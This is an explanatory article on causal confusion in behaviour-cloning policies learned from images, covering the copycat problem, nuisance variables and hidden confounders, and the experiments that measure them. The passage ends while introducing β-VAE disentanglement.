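# Confounded imitation learning from images: how visual nuisance features mislead behaviour-cloning policies

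## Behaviour cloning and the causes of an expert's actions

Behaviour cloning trains a machine to do a task by copying someone who can already do it. A person performs the task many times while a computer records the camera images and the person's commands, and a neural network then learns to predict the command from the image. The idea dates from the 1960s, and engineers now use it for self-driving cars and robot arms. However, the images also contain many details that the person was not responding to, and some of these happen to correlate with the person's commands. A network that relies on such details can predict the recorded commands almost perfectly and still fail when it controls the machine. Researchers call this failure causal confusion, or causal misidentification.

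Suppose a robot arm is learning to pick up a cup. An operator steers the arm through the task two hundred times while a fixed camera films the table. The cup stands on a small red mat, and between runs the operator always moves the two together to a new spot. The operator aims at the cup and ignores the mat, but the recordings don't show this. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) use almost the same scene in *CIVIL*, with a bowl that always stands next to the cup, and ask how the robot could know whether to reach for the cup or for the place beside the bowl.

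### What the training optimises

The two hundred recordings are the demonstrations. Each consists of pairs (x, a), where x is the camera image at one moment and a is the command the operator gave at that moment. The operator is the expert here, though Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that an existing control program can also be the expert. A policy is a rule that turns an observation into an action. Here it is a neural network π_θ with adjustable weights θ, and training adjusts θ until the loss, a measure of error, is small.

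Two losses are standard, and Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Ratatouille*, set them side by side. When the expert chooses from a list of discrete actions, the policy outputs a probability for each, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of what the expert did:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim D}\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$$

The symbol E stands for the average over the set of demonstrations D. A policy that gave the recorded action a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1 on that pair; one that gave it 0.1 incurs 2.3. When actions are continuous, such as joint velocities, the usual choice is the squared error:

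$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim D}\,\lVert \pi_\theta(x) - a \rVert^2$$

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physical AI* that, in current systems, x may include past observations and a statement of the task, a may be a chunk of several consecutive actions, and policies built on diffusion models have specialised losses. All of these systems are still trained to fit the actions in the demonstrations.

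With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the first loss is lowest when the policy reproduces p(a | x), which is how often the expert took action a when the observation was x. The second is lowest when the policy outputs the expert's average action given x. Both targets depend only on which actions accompanied which observations in the recordings, not on why the expert chose those actions.

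Engineers can evaluate the trained policy by its held-out error or its closed-loop performance. Held-out error is the training loss computed on demonstrations kept out of training. Closed-loop performance is how often the arm picks up the cup when the policy itself acts, receives a new image, and acts again until the attempt ends. Held-out error is easier to measure because it doesn't require a robot or simulator, but Gao and colleagues warn that low imitation error does not guarantee closed-loop success.

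A little algebra makes the danger concrete. Measure positions along the table in centimetres: c for the cup, m for the mat, g for the gripper. The expert always commands the movement c − g, straight to the cup. Now consider the family of policies

$$\pi_w = w\,c + (1-w)\,m - g$$

The policy goes to the cup when w = 1, to the mat when w = 0, and to a point between them for values in between. Its mean squared error is (1 − w)² times the average of (m − c)². In the demonstrations m and c are always equal, so the error is zero for every w. This is also true of the held-out demonstrations, because the operator filmed them at the same table with the same mat. But if the cup is 20 cm away from the mat, the policy with w = 0.5 closes its gripper 10 cm from the cup.

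If the mat had slipped a centimetre or so in some of the runs, the loss would be lowest at w = 1, but only slightly, because the penalty for following the mat grows with the square of the distance between the mat and the cup. In a real network, training sets w implicitly, and a big patch of saturated red may well be easier for the network to detect than a small cup.

### From pixels to factors

The policies in that family received c, m and g as three separate numbers. A colour camera image of 640 by 480 pixels is instead a list of 921,600 brightness values, none of which is the position of the cup. Moving the cup a few centimetres changes thousands of those values together, and a single pixel may show the cup in one frame and the mat or the gripper in the next. Deleting an entry from the list therefore cannot remove the mat from the policy's input.

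Most causal theory starts from variables that somebody has already named and measured. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) drew attention to the need to construct these variables from raw pixels before looking for causal relations between them. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) describes the general task as going from a large number of pixels to a much smaller number of causal variables and the mechanisms that connect them.

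One answer would be a disentangled representation, which encodes the image as a short list of numbers, or coordinates, that each track one factor of variation. For example, the first could track the cup's position, the second the mat's, the third the gripper's, and perhaps another the lighting. The policy could then ignore the mat by dropping the second coordinate. With n coordinates, there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which to keep, one of which is correct.

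It matters that each coordinate tracks only one factor. An encoder could instead produce the two numbers c + m and c − m, which hold the same information as c and m, so a network could recover either position from them. But both coordinates now depend on both the cup and the mat. Dropping either one loses part of the cup's position, and keeping both keeps the mat. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) assumes disentangled inputs for this reason. When coordinates mix causes with other factors, looking for the causes is no longer a search over 2ⁿ choices of which coordinates to keep.

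### The causal graph of imitation

We assume for now that the factors are available. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine use a causal graph to describe how these factors relate to the expert's action. An arrow from one variable to another in the graph means that the first directly influences the second.

The graph has three layers. The top layer, Z, is the previous state and the previous action. Arrows run from Z to every factor in the present image X, because the cup and the mat are where they were before unless the arm moved them, and the gripper is wherever the last command took it. Only some of these factors have arrows to the expert's present action A. The positions of the cup and the gripper do, but the position of the mat does not. At the next time step, the present state and action become the new Z, and the pattern repeats.

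Three definitions follow from this picture. A cause of the expert's action is a factor with an arrow into A: change it, and the expert would act differently. A nuisance variable has no arrow into A and yet correlates with A in the demonstrations. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and here that is Z, which places both the mat and the cup and so makes the mat's position a good predictor of where the expert will reach. (Usage wobbles on this last term. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, write of masking "observed confounders" and mean the nuisance variables.)

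Whether a feature is a cause of the expert's actions depends on the expert's rule, which cannot be determined from the image alone. If the job were to set the cup down on the red mat, the mat's position would be a cause. Dai and colleagues mention a user who wants the robot to handle only objects of a certain colour. Colour is a cause for that user, but it is irrelevant to most tasks with cups.

### Observing a factor and setting it

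A path in the graph runs from the mat back up to Z, down to the cup, and on to the action A. Pfrommer and colleagues review the two rules of causal inference that apply to this path. Association passes through a common cause (a fork) and through an intermediate step (a chain), unless the variable in the middle is held fixed. Here neither Z nor the cup is held fixed, so the mat and the action are associated even though neither influences the other.

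Intervening on a variable X, written do(X), means setting its value from outside instead of observing it. Intervening on the mat breaks the path because it removes the arrow from Z into the mat. All other arrows in the graph stay in place.

Say the cup stands on the left half of the table in half of the demonstrations and on the right half in the others. Among the recordings with the mat on the left, the expert reached left every time:

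$$p(A = \text{left} \mid \text{mat} = \text{left}) = 1$$

Now let someone place the mat on the left by hand, wherever the cup happens to be. The expert still reaches for the cup, which is on the left half of the time:

$$p(A = \text{left} \mid do(\text{mat} = \text{left})) = 0.5$$

That equals the expert's overall rate of reaching left, so setting the mat has no effect. For the cup, observing and setting both give a probability of 1. Here, the cup is a cause because the two probabilities agree, and the mat is a nuisance variable because they differ. In *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, Bo and Ghassami (2026) ask the general question in nearly these terms: how would the expert's action change if we set the current state ourselves? Cloning fits the observed frequencies, which may not match the frequencies we would get by setting the state.

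The gap between p(A | X) and p(A | do(X)) exists for single factors but closes for the complete image, so cloning's target is not entirely wrong. Once every factor in X is known, the mat gives no further information about A. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) proves a version of this for a single decision. If the learner sees everything the expert acts on, and no hidden variable influences both the action and its outcome, copying the expert's conditional frequencies yields the expert's performance.

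No demonstration shows the cup away from the mat, so p(A | X) is undefined for such images and the loss does not constrain what the policy does with them. A policy that used only the true causes would still act correctly. De Haan and colleagues also prove a converse. Under mild assumptions, a learner whose model matches the expert's p(A | do(X)) for every X, including combinations that nobody recorded, must have the expert's causal graph. One can therefore describe the same failure as a policy that uses the wrong factors or as a set of demonstrations that lacks some combinations of factors, and much of the disagreement over remedies starts from this choice.

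### Covariate shift

The images missing from the demonstrations matter because the policy can encounter them at deployment. This happens through covariate shift, in which the inputs a policy was trained on differ from those it receives once its own actions affect what the camera films. The expert's steady movements shaped the images in the demonstrations, but at deployment a slightly clumsy approach by the policy may knock the cup off the mat, which the expert never did. The next image then shows the cup and the mat in different places, and a policy with w near zero reaches for the empty mat. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an early error leads to a state the demonstrator rarely visited, where a further error is more likely. Theorists have bounded how fast such errors accumulate. The expert's rule stays the same throughout, and only the mix of situations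 changes. Bo and Ghassami distinguish this shift from one with an outside cause, such as someone buying a blue mat or recalibrating the camera. Either kind can weaken the relationship between a nuisance variable and the action it used to predict.

### Nuisance variables and hidden confounders

The phrase "confounded imitation" also refers to a different problem, and the two are easy to mix up in the literature. In the cup example, the image contains everything the expert responds to, along with things the expert ignores. The same is true of the field's standard example, a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes this setting as one where the expert and imitator observe the same inputs, but the imitator doesn't know which inputs cause the expert's actions.

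A hidden confounder is something the expert reacts to that the imitator cannot observe. Suppose the operator can feel through the controls that some cups are full, and lifts those slowly. The cups are opaque, so no representation of the image, disentangled or not, will reveal the reason. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a car horn that a human driver hears but a video dataset does not contain. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) uses "confounded imitation learning" to mean this problem. In its example, drivers know from the weather forecast that the road is icy and slow down. A cloned policy that sees its own past actions but not the forecast can keep driving fast on ice, because its past actions match those of drivers in the data when there was no ice.

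Zhang and colleagues show with a small calculation how much a hidden confounder can harm an imitator. In their example, a learner copies how drivers accelerate from drone footage of motorway traffic. The drivers also respond to the tail light of the car in front, which the drone cannot see. In the toy version, every variable is 0 or 1, and the driver always picks the one action that suits the light. In the drone's data, the driver seems to choose each action at random, half of the time. A clone that reproduces those frequencies exactly does choose at random, so it is right only half of the time, while the driver is always right. More drone footage would not help, because it would also leave out the tail light.

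The two problems are not perfectly distinct. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, argue that one can also model causal confusion as the effect of a hidden variable that influences both earlier states and the expert's current action. They also distinguish hidden confounders that the expert can observe from those that the expert cannot. In practice, the symptoms differ enough to treat the problems separately. A hidden confounder leaves the imitator with too little information, so an extra sensor, such as a scale under the cup, would help. When the problem is nuisance variables, the imitator already has more information than it needs, and an extra sensor may make matters worse by adding another variable that happens to correlate with the expert's actions.

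## How a visible trace of the last action misleads a cloned policy

The best-known nuisance variable in imitation learning is a dashboard light described by de Haan and colleagues. They imagine two networks with the same architecture that learn to drive from the same recordings. One network's input images show the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other's have the dashboard masked out. Both networks reach a low training loss, but only the one trained without the dashboard drives well on the road. An indicator on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other network has learned to brake only when the indicator is already on.

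This example is an illustration, not an experiment. The important difference from the red mat under the cup is that the policy's own commands switch the light on and off, while the mat stays where somebody put it.

### How the light comes to replace the road

Nearly every command in a driving recording is the same as the one in the frame before. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian, for example, holds the pedal down until the pedestrian has crossed. The light shows the last command, so it predicts the next one very well. As with the mat, the correlation comes from the previous state and action. A pedestrian on the crossing made the driver brake, which switched on the light, and the driver is still braking because the pedestrian is still there. If a mechanic rewired the light to flash at random, the driver would brake as before.

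Using the light still lowers the training loss, and it is easy to use because it occupies the same few pixels in every image and has only two states. Pedestrians are harder to detect because they vary in size and clothing, and parked cars hide some of them.

In the recordings, the light carried information about pedestrians only because a human watched the road and pressed the pedal, which updated the light one frame later. At deployment nobody is watching the road, so the light no longer carries that information and shows only the policy's own last command. If that command was to keep driving, the light is off, so the policy keeps driving and the light stays off.

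Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, gave the name "copycat problem" to the form of causal confusion in which the nuisance variable is the expert's previous action. They expect it when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from its inputs. Their example is a car that waits at a red light and moves off when the light turns green. A policy that only repeats the previous command makes one mistake in the whole recording, when the light changes, but on the road it never moves. Driving researchers also call this the inertia problem.

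### The brake light in numbers

The invented numbers below illustrate how accurately a policy must detect pedestrians before it stops relying on the light. Each step lasts a tenth of a second. The driver brakes exactly when a pedestrian is in the way, and switches between braking and driving with probability 0.02 per step, or about once every five seconds. The light shows the last command. The network also extracts a visual cue from the windscreen, either "pedestrian" or "clear road". This cue is right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent from step to step.

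Now the light is off and the cue indicates a pedestrian. The odds that the driver in the recordings was braking at such a moment are

$$\frac{P(\text{brake}\mid\text{light off, pedestrian seen})}{P(\text{drive}\mid\text{light off, pedestrian seen})}=\frac{0.02}{0.98}\times\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx 0.39$$

The odds that a driver who was not braking has just started braking are 0.02/0.98. The cue indicates a pedestrian 19 times as often when there is one as when there isn't, so multiplying by 19 gives odds of 0.39, or a probability of 0.28. A policy that picks the more likely action therefore keeps driving.

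This is the right answer for the recordings. When the cue indicated a pedestrian and the light was off, the cue was usually mistaken, because the driver would almost always have been braking already for a real pedestrian. But when the policy controls the car, there is no driver to turn the light on. At the next step the light is still off and the odds are still 0.39, so the policy keeps driving and never starts to brake.

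The numbers are symmetric, so a policy that is already braking never stops braking either. The more likely action always matches the light, whatever the visual cue shows. This policy predicts 98% of the recorded commands correctly, while a policy without the light has to follow the visual cue and gets 95%. The best achievable negative log-likelihood is also lower with the light, at about 0.05 compared with about 0.20 without it.

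The mistakes in the remaining 2% all fall on frames where the driver switches, the only frames in which the driver reacts to anything new. On those frames, the policy with the light is always wrong and the policy without it is right 95% of the time, a difference hidden by an average over all frames.

Some policies sample an action from their predicted probabilities instead of picking the most likely one. Such a policy would brake with probability 0.28 whenever a pedestrian was in view and the light was off. On average it would start braking on about the fourth step, while a policy without the light would nearly always start on the first. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe the same behaviour in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, where a copycat car that meets a pedestrian usually brakes late or doesn't brake at all.

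Better vision can reverse the result. If the cue is right with probability v, the policy brakes for the pedestrian when v/(1 − v) exceeds 0.98/0.02, or 49, which happens when v is above 0.98. At 99%, the odds favour braking by about 2 to 1. In general, the cue has to be right more often than the expert repeats the last action, so a higher frame rate requires a more reliable cue. If the same driver is recorded five times as often, switches occur in about 0.4% of steps instead of 2%, and the cue has to be right more than about 99.6% of the time.

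Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, give a similar condition for real policies. They call the frames where past actions fail to predict the present one changepoints. Training favours the copycat when the share of changepoints is smaller than the error that the best-performing policy makes on the recordings. In the brake-light example, the share is 0.02 and the error is 0.05, so the condition holds. Anything that makes good driving hard to learn, such as cluttered images or noisy demonstrations, raises that error and favours copying. They admit that the argument isn't rigorous, since some other policy might both fit the recordings better than the copycat and earn a higher reward. The argument still explains why the problem doesn't look like ordinary overfitting, because the copycat is the better predictor on held-out recordings as well as on the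 training set.

### How traces get into the input

Cameras pick up many indicators besides brake lights, such as speedometers, status lamps on a robot, and the score in a video game. Engineers also feed some readings to the policy directly as numbers, including the vehicle's speed and sometimes the last command.

Stacked frames also reveal the last action, though less obviously. Engineers often give the policy the last few images because a single image can't show how fast the car in front is moving, or what was visible before a lorry blocked the view. But the difference between two successive images also shows how the camera moved, and hence roughly what the last command was, even without a dashboard light to indicate it. Chuang and colleagues explain in causal terms that the earlier expert actions produced the image history, so the history contains information about them.

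This may be why cloned policies often do worse when they have access to past observations than when they see only the present one. Wen and colleagues' 2021 paper cites reports of this spanning more than 15 years. The result is odd, since a policy could always ignore the extra observations. *BPP* (2026) notes that most high-performing robot policies still use only the current observation, and *Workspace Models* (2026) lists copycat behaviour among the risks of long histories.

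The scene can also show what the arm has been doing. A half-open drawer shows that the arm has been pulling it, and an arm that has been pulling usually keeps pulling. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists related failures in robot manipulation: irrelevant objects in the demonstrations mislead visual policies, and some general-purpose policies tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the written instruction. The copycat explanation fits these failures only loosely, because the objects and viewpoint have more to do with which task is under way than with the last command. A policy that relies on them can still do well on held-out recordings, because they predict the actions there too.

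### Better predictions, worse control

If a policy uses a trace of the last action, giving it the trace should lower its held-out error but worsen its closed-loop performance. De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the last action to the policy's input. They used MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to leave a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning.

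For each task, they trained two policies with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. In the condition they call "confounded", the input included the previous action, either as an extra number or as a small digit printed in the corner of the game screen, although the digit is a nuisance variable and not a confounder. In the "original" condition, they left the game screen unchanged, and for tasks without images they replaced the extra number with random noise.

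All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. The original policies approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. The confounded policies needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the confounded policy had a lower validation loss than the original but also a lower reward.

In their MountainCar measurements, the previous action, which is the nuisance variable, carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's next action, while the two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits. Ranking the inputs by how well they predicted the expert would therefore put the nuisance variable ahead of one of the causes.

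De Haan and colleagues say that they added the nuisance variables deliberately to make evaluation easier. This invites the objection that they created the problem themselves by printing the previous action on the screen. For evidence from a more realistic setting, they cite an experiment that others had run for another purpose. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Each policy saw the view through the windscreen and an overhead map of nearby cars and pedestrians, which the system drew from its own detections. In some versions, the map also showed the path the car had just taken.

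The game's navigation system served as the expert and supplied 2.5 million frames. The policies then drove in eight places that were not in the training data, ten times in each. If a car got stuck for 30 seconds, the game's own driver took over, and the researchers counted this as an intervention. They ran the comparison with the overhead picture turned to the car's direction of travel and again with north always at the top:

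| Overhead picture | Past path shown | Held-out loss | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| Direction of travel | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| North at the top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| North at the top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |

Wang and colleagues call the loss "perplexity", but it is a negative log-likelihood, which is why it can be below 1. A loss of 0.834 means that the policy typically gave the expert's action a probability of about 0.43, and a loss of 0.989 corresponds to about 0.37. The policies that saw their past path predicted the expert better but drove about half as far between interventions. De Haan and colleagues reprint the two rows to show this pattern.

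The collision counts vary a lot between runs (6.49 ± 5.72, for example), so no single comparison is very reliable, but the pattern is the same in both orientations. It appeared even though Wang and colleagues had regularly disturbed the expert's driving so that the recordings would include recoveries from mistakes. Adding a road map to the overhead picture also shortened the distance between interventions, but only the past path improved prediction; the map made the held-out loss slightly worse.

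The explanation is less certain than the numbers. Wang and colleagues attribute the numbers to behaviour cloning's tendency to overfit to the expert's data distribution, while De Haan and colleagues interpret them as strong evidence of causal confusion. Nobody checked whether the policies with history were repeating their own past movements.

### Pong without the scoreboard

Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found a nuisance variable that nobody had added. The Pong screen shows the score. A player who wants to return the ball has no use for it, but it is visible in every frame of the demonstrations. They trained cloned policies on the ordinary screen and on a version with the score masked out, then tested each policy on both. Pong results run from −21, for losing every point, to +21, and these are averages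 over four runs:

| Trained on | Tested with score visible | Tested with score masked |
|---|---|---|
| Score visible | 3.1 ± 1.4 | −15.6 ± 9.2 |
| Score masked | 15.9 ± 0.4 | 16.6 ± 0.6 |

The drop from 3.1 to −15.6 may have occurred because networks often do badly on images that look unlike their training images. However, the policy trained without the score also faced an unfamiliar screen when the score came back, and its results barely suffered. It is better to compare the two policies with the score visible, because both were then playing the ordinary game. In that comparison, hiding the score during training raised the result by almost 13 points.

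Unlike a brake light, which shows the last command, the score sums up what all the earlier commands achieved. It may predict the paddle's movement because the demonstrator was a trained program. If its games resembled one another, the score could have indicated which rally came next. This explanation is a guess, but the result doesn't depend on it.

Park and colleagues found a similar problem in the racing game Enduro using an attention map, which shows where a network's activity is concentrated. The cloned policy concentrated on the scoreboard and a small region around its own car, and missed the cars it was approaching. They also followed a Pong policy through training, with de Haan and colleagues' digit on the screen, and compared its accuracy on five held-out demonstrations with its score in the game. Accuracy and score did not rise and fall together, so choosing the version with the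 best held-out accuracy could easily have meant choosing one that played badly.

The effect of the digit looks less uniform in Park and colleagues' larger comparison than in the original tests. They trained plain cloned policies on 27 Atari games, with and without the last action printed on the screen. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%, the average was 82% without the digit and 73% with it. The digit lowered the score in 18 games and raised it in eight, including Enduro and UpNDown, which de Haan and colleagues had used to demonstrate the problem. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because Park and colleagues used other demonstrations and gave the policy one frame instead of two. But a trace of the last action evidently doesn't ruin every cloned policy that can see it.

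The Pong result fell from 3.7 to 3.2 when the digit appeared, a tiny loss compared with the one the scoreboard had already caused. Benchmarks that compare a "clean" screen with a "confounded" one can understate the problem, because the clean screen may also contain nuisance variables.

Stacking frames lowered the scores too. On eight of the games, with the digit on the screen throughout, policies given four frames averaged 62%, compared with 71% for those given one, although a single frame doesn't show which way anything is moving.

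### Measuring how much a policy copies

So far, the evidence for copying has been poor control. Wen and colleagues measured copying more directly in 2020. They used six simulated robots, including Hopper, and hid the velocities, so the policy had to estimate the robot's motion from two successive observations, which were joint positions rather than images. After training, they recorded the cloned policy's actions and trained a small separate network to predict each action from the previous nine alone. They did the same with the expert's actions. If the policy was copying, its actions should have been easier to predict than the expert's.

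The cloned policies were easier to predict than the expert in all six tasks. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the squared prediction error for the cloned policy was just under a third of the error for the expert. In Hopper it was about an eighth, and in Humanoid less than a thirtieth. Across the six tasks, the policies with the largest gap in prediction error from the expert tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward. One walking robot kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and fell over. Some HalfCheetah policies never started to move.

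These results fit the copycat explanation well, but they don't prove it. A robot that has fallen over or never set off produces very predictable actions, so poor performance could cause predictability as well as result from it. Training on squared error also smooths out any randomness in the expert's behaviour, which would make the policy more predictable even if it didn't copy its previous action. The correlation is also based on only six tasks, with one data point each.

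The same paper shows that more information doesn't always make imitation worse. In five of the six tasks, the policy given two observations got a higher reward than the policy given one. In HalfCheetah the reward rose from −38 to 820, compared with 1336 for the expert. The second observation provided velocities that the robot needed, but it also revealed the previous action, and the policies remained well below the expert. An improvement from adding a second frame therefore doesn't rule out that the policy is copying the previous action.

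Wen and colleagues point out that de Haan and colleagues' experiments are all copycat cases too, because each adds the previous action to the input. The evidence for causal confusion is therefore narrower than the term suggests. Much of it concerns traces of the previous action, which researchers often added to the input themselves. Pong's scoreboard is the main exception. All four sets of experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used games or simulators, with networks far smaller than those that now control robots.

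### The copycat problem in newer policies

In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the predictability test on newer policies. They compared policies that output a single best guess, as the older ones did, with diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a sequence of actions. Both kinds learned three simulated manipulation tasks from demonstrations. The single-guess policies still copied, because their actions were more predictable from the previous action than the expert's were. But the diffusion policies' actions depended on past actions 10 to 100 times less than the expert's did, on the paper's measure.

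Copying the last action is one way for history to mislead a policy, but in some current systems it may not be the main one. Torne and colleagues found that, over six simulated tasks, diffusion policies got clearly worse when they received a history of observations, while the older kind, which did copy, did not show the same drop. If copying were the only reason that history hurts, the diffusion policies should have benefited from it. *BPP* adds that even without explicit past actions, a long series of observations contains many irrelevant patterns that a policy can pick up.

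Generating actions from noise may not protect a policy against copying its last action. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) used flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, to train a policy to fly a drone through simulated forests. The training set held about 5.5 million frames from an expert program that had information the drone lacked. The policy received colour and depth images, a goal, and the drone's own state, which included the last velocity command. On held-out frames, the median error of its first predicted velocity was only 0.02 m/s, but it failed all 60 of its test missions.

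Lee found the reason by taking a frame from the expert's flights, replacing one input with the same input from another frame, and measuring how much the policy's command changed. Replacing the image or the goal changed the command by a median of 0.01 m/s. Replacing the last command changed it by 0.85 m/s and brought it close to the correct command for the other frame. The policy therefore relied almost entirely on the last command and barely used the camera image.

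This intervention on the policy's inputs is better evidence of copying than the predictability test, because a drone that has already crashed can't produce the result. Copying also explains the low held-out error. In the expert's flights, the last command was typically within about 0.02 m/s of the next one, so repeating it gave nearly perfect predictions. The trace here was a number rather than part of the image, but the mechanism is the same as in the brake-light example.

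When Lee removed the last command from the input, as one would mask the dashboard, the policy began to copy the drone's measured velocity instead. Velocity is much harder to remove, because the policy needs it to determine how hard to brake. Guo and colleagues observe that researchers have so far needed a separate fix for each such case, unless they use the general but demanding remedy of asking the expert for new labels while the policy runs.

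## Disentangle the image, then test which factors matter

De Haan and colleagues propose finding out which factors the expert responds to and hiding the others from the policy. An encoder first converts each image into a short list of factors. A single network then learns to act from any subset of them, and a search looks for the subset that works best when the policy is in control.

### The case for hiding nuisance variables

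De Haan and colleagues model any shift between the demonstrations and deployment as an intervention on the state X. For example, the policy receives the same image of a cup off its mat whether the gripper knocked it off or an experimenter moved it. A policy that matches the expert's p(A | do(X)) for every X can therefore handle any shift in X. The expert doesn't respond to nuisance variables, so this policy doesn't either.

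Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026), in *TransMASK*, make the same case for robot arms: a robust policy should attend to the features that a human expert would attend to. They divide the state into the part μ that the expert uses and the nuisance part η. The expert's rule then satisfies

$$\pi^*(\mu, \eta) = \pi^*(\mu, \eta')$$

for any two values of the nuisance part. Multiplying every coordinate of η by zero gives the policy the same property. But this only works in a disentangled representation, where the nuisance variables have coordinates of their own.

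Occasionally a nuisance variable already has its own input, and engineers know which one it is. Guo and colleagues trained a small network to correct the actions of a large, frozen robot policy by predicting the operator's action minus the large policy's action. They proved that if the small network also receives the large policy's action as an input, its training is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, because it can cancel the large policy's action exactly. More data doesn't help, so they left that input out. Nuisance variables in an image have no separate input to remove, and often nobody knows in advance which factors they are.

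### What a fully robust policy must have learned

De Haan and colleagues' Proposition 1 is the converse result mentioned earlier: matching the expert under every intervention requires the expert's causal graph. Let G* be the expert's graph and Ĝ the learner's. Both have the three layers described earlier (the past, the present factors and the action), so they can differ only in which factors have an arrow to the action. Suppose that

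$$p_{G^*}(A \mid do(X)) = p_{\hat G}(A \mid do(X)) \quad \text{for all } X \text{ and } A$$

and that the learner's model is faithful, meaning that its probabilities contain no independences beyond those that its graph implies. Then Ĝ = G*.

Setting the factors from outside removes the arrows from the past into them, so the only remaining route from a factor to the action is a direct arrow. The two models have the same probabilities under these conditions, so the same factors are independent of the action in both. By faithfulness, these are exactly the factors with no arrow to the action, so the two graphs have the same arrows.

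The faithfulness assumption excludes some unusual cases. For example, an expert might brake when exactly one of two lamps is on, where each lamp is independently on half of the time. Braking is then statistically independent of each lamp alone, although both are causes. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists such "xor-type" connections as one way faithfulness can fail. Few experts behave like this, so the assumption is not very restrictive here.

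Exact agreement for every X is a much stronger demand than a robot needs to meet if it only has to cope with a mat that slips a few centimetres. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves a more general result that only requires the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible policy, to stay below some bound across a large set of shifts. Such an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data, and the approximation becomes exact for an optimal agent. Neither theorem provides a practical way to learn the expert's graph from demonstrations.

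### Why the recordings can't identify the causes

Some algorithms infer causal graphs from recorded data alone, and running one on the demonstrations would be convenient. The widely used PC algorithm looks for pairs of variables that become independent once other variables are known, and removes the edge between them.

In the graph of imitation, this means that a factor should be a cause of the expert's action exactly when it helps to predict that action once we know Z, again the previous state and action. The mat's position should not help, because it is related to the action only through Z, but the cup's position should, because it has its own arrow to the action.

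However, the cup moves only when the arm moves it, so the previous position of everything in the scene and the last command determine where the cup is now. Its current position therefore adds no information either, and the test gives the same result for the cup as for the mat.

On MountainCar with the previous action added, de Haan and colleagues compared the information that each factor carries about the expert's next action, in bits, with what remains once the past is known:

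| Factor | Role | Information about the action | Information once the past is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Velocity | Cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action | Nuisance variable | 0.654 | 0.027 |

All three factors add almost no information once the past is known, so an algorithm that relied on this test would identify none of them as a cause of the expert's actions. The small remaining values don't help identify the causes. The previous action is part of Z, so its true value in the last column must be zero and its 0.027 bits can only be estimation error, and both causes score less than that.

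The test fails because recordings of this kind violate faithfulness, meaning that the data contain independences the graph doesn't imply. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives a minimal example, a chain X → Y → Z in which Y is a function of X. The PC algorithm deletes the true arrow from Y to Z because Y adds no information about Z once X is known. It also correctly rejects an arrow from X to Z, because X adds no information about Z once Y is known. If X is the past, Y the cup and Z the action, the algorithm finds no cause for the action. Faithfulness is a safer assumption in Proposition 1, where somebody sets the factors from outside and the past no longer determines them.

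The same difficulty arises in many realistic tasks. De Haan and colleagues point out that a goal influences every action but stays constant throughout a task, so it can always be inferred from the past. The test could still detect causes that change unpredictably, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, but it would miss a parked car.

Researchers have modified these algorithms to detect deterministic relations. According to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), the modified versions still only narrow the answer to a class of graphs that fit the data equally well, and they don't allow for hidden confounders. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the learner has to intervene.

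### Turning the image into factors

Before it can intervene on factors, the learner has to extract them from the image. De Haan and colleagues use a β-VAE, a variant of the variational autoencoder. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image x into a short code z, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from the code. In the variational kind, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each coordinate, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. Higgins (2017), in *Beta-VAE*, introduced the weight β in the training objective, which the two networks maximise together:

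$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

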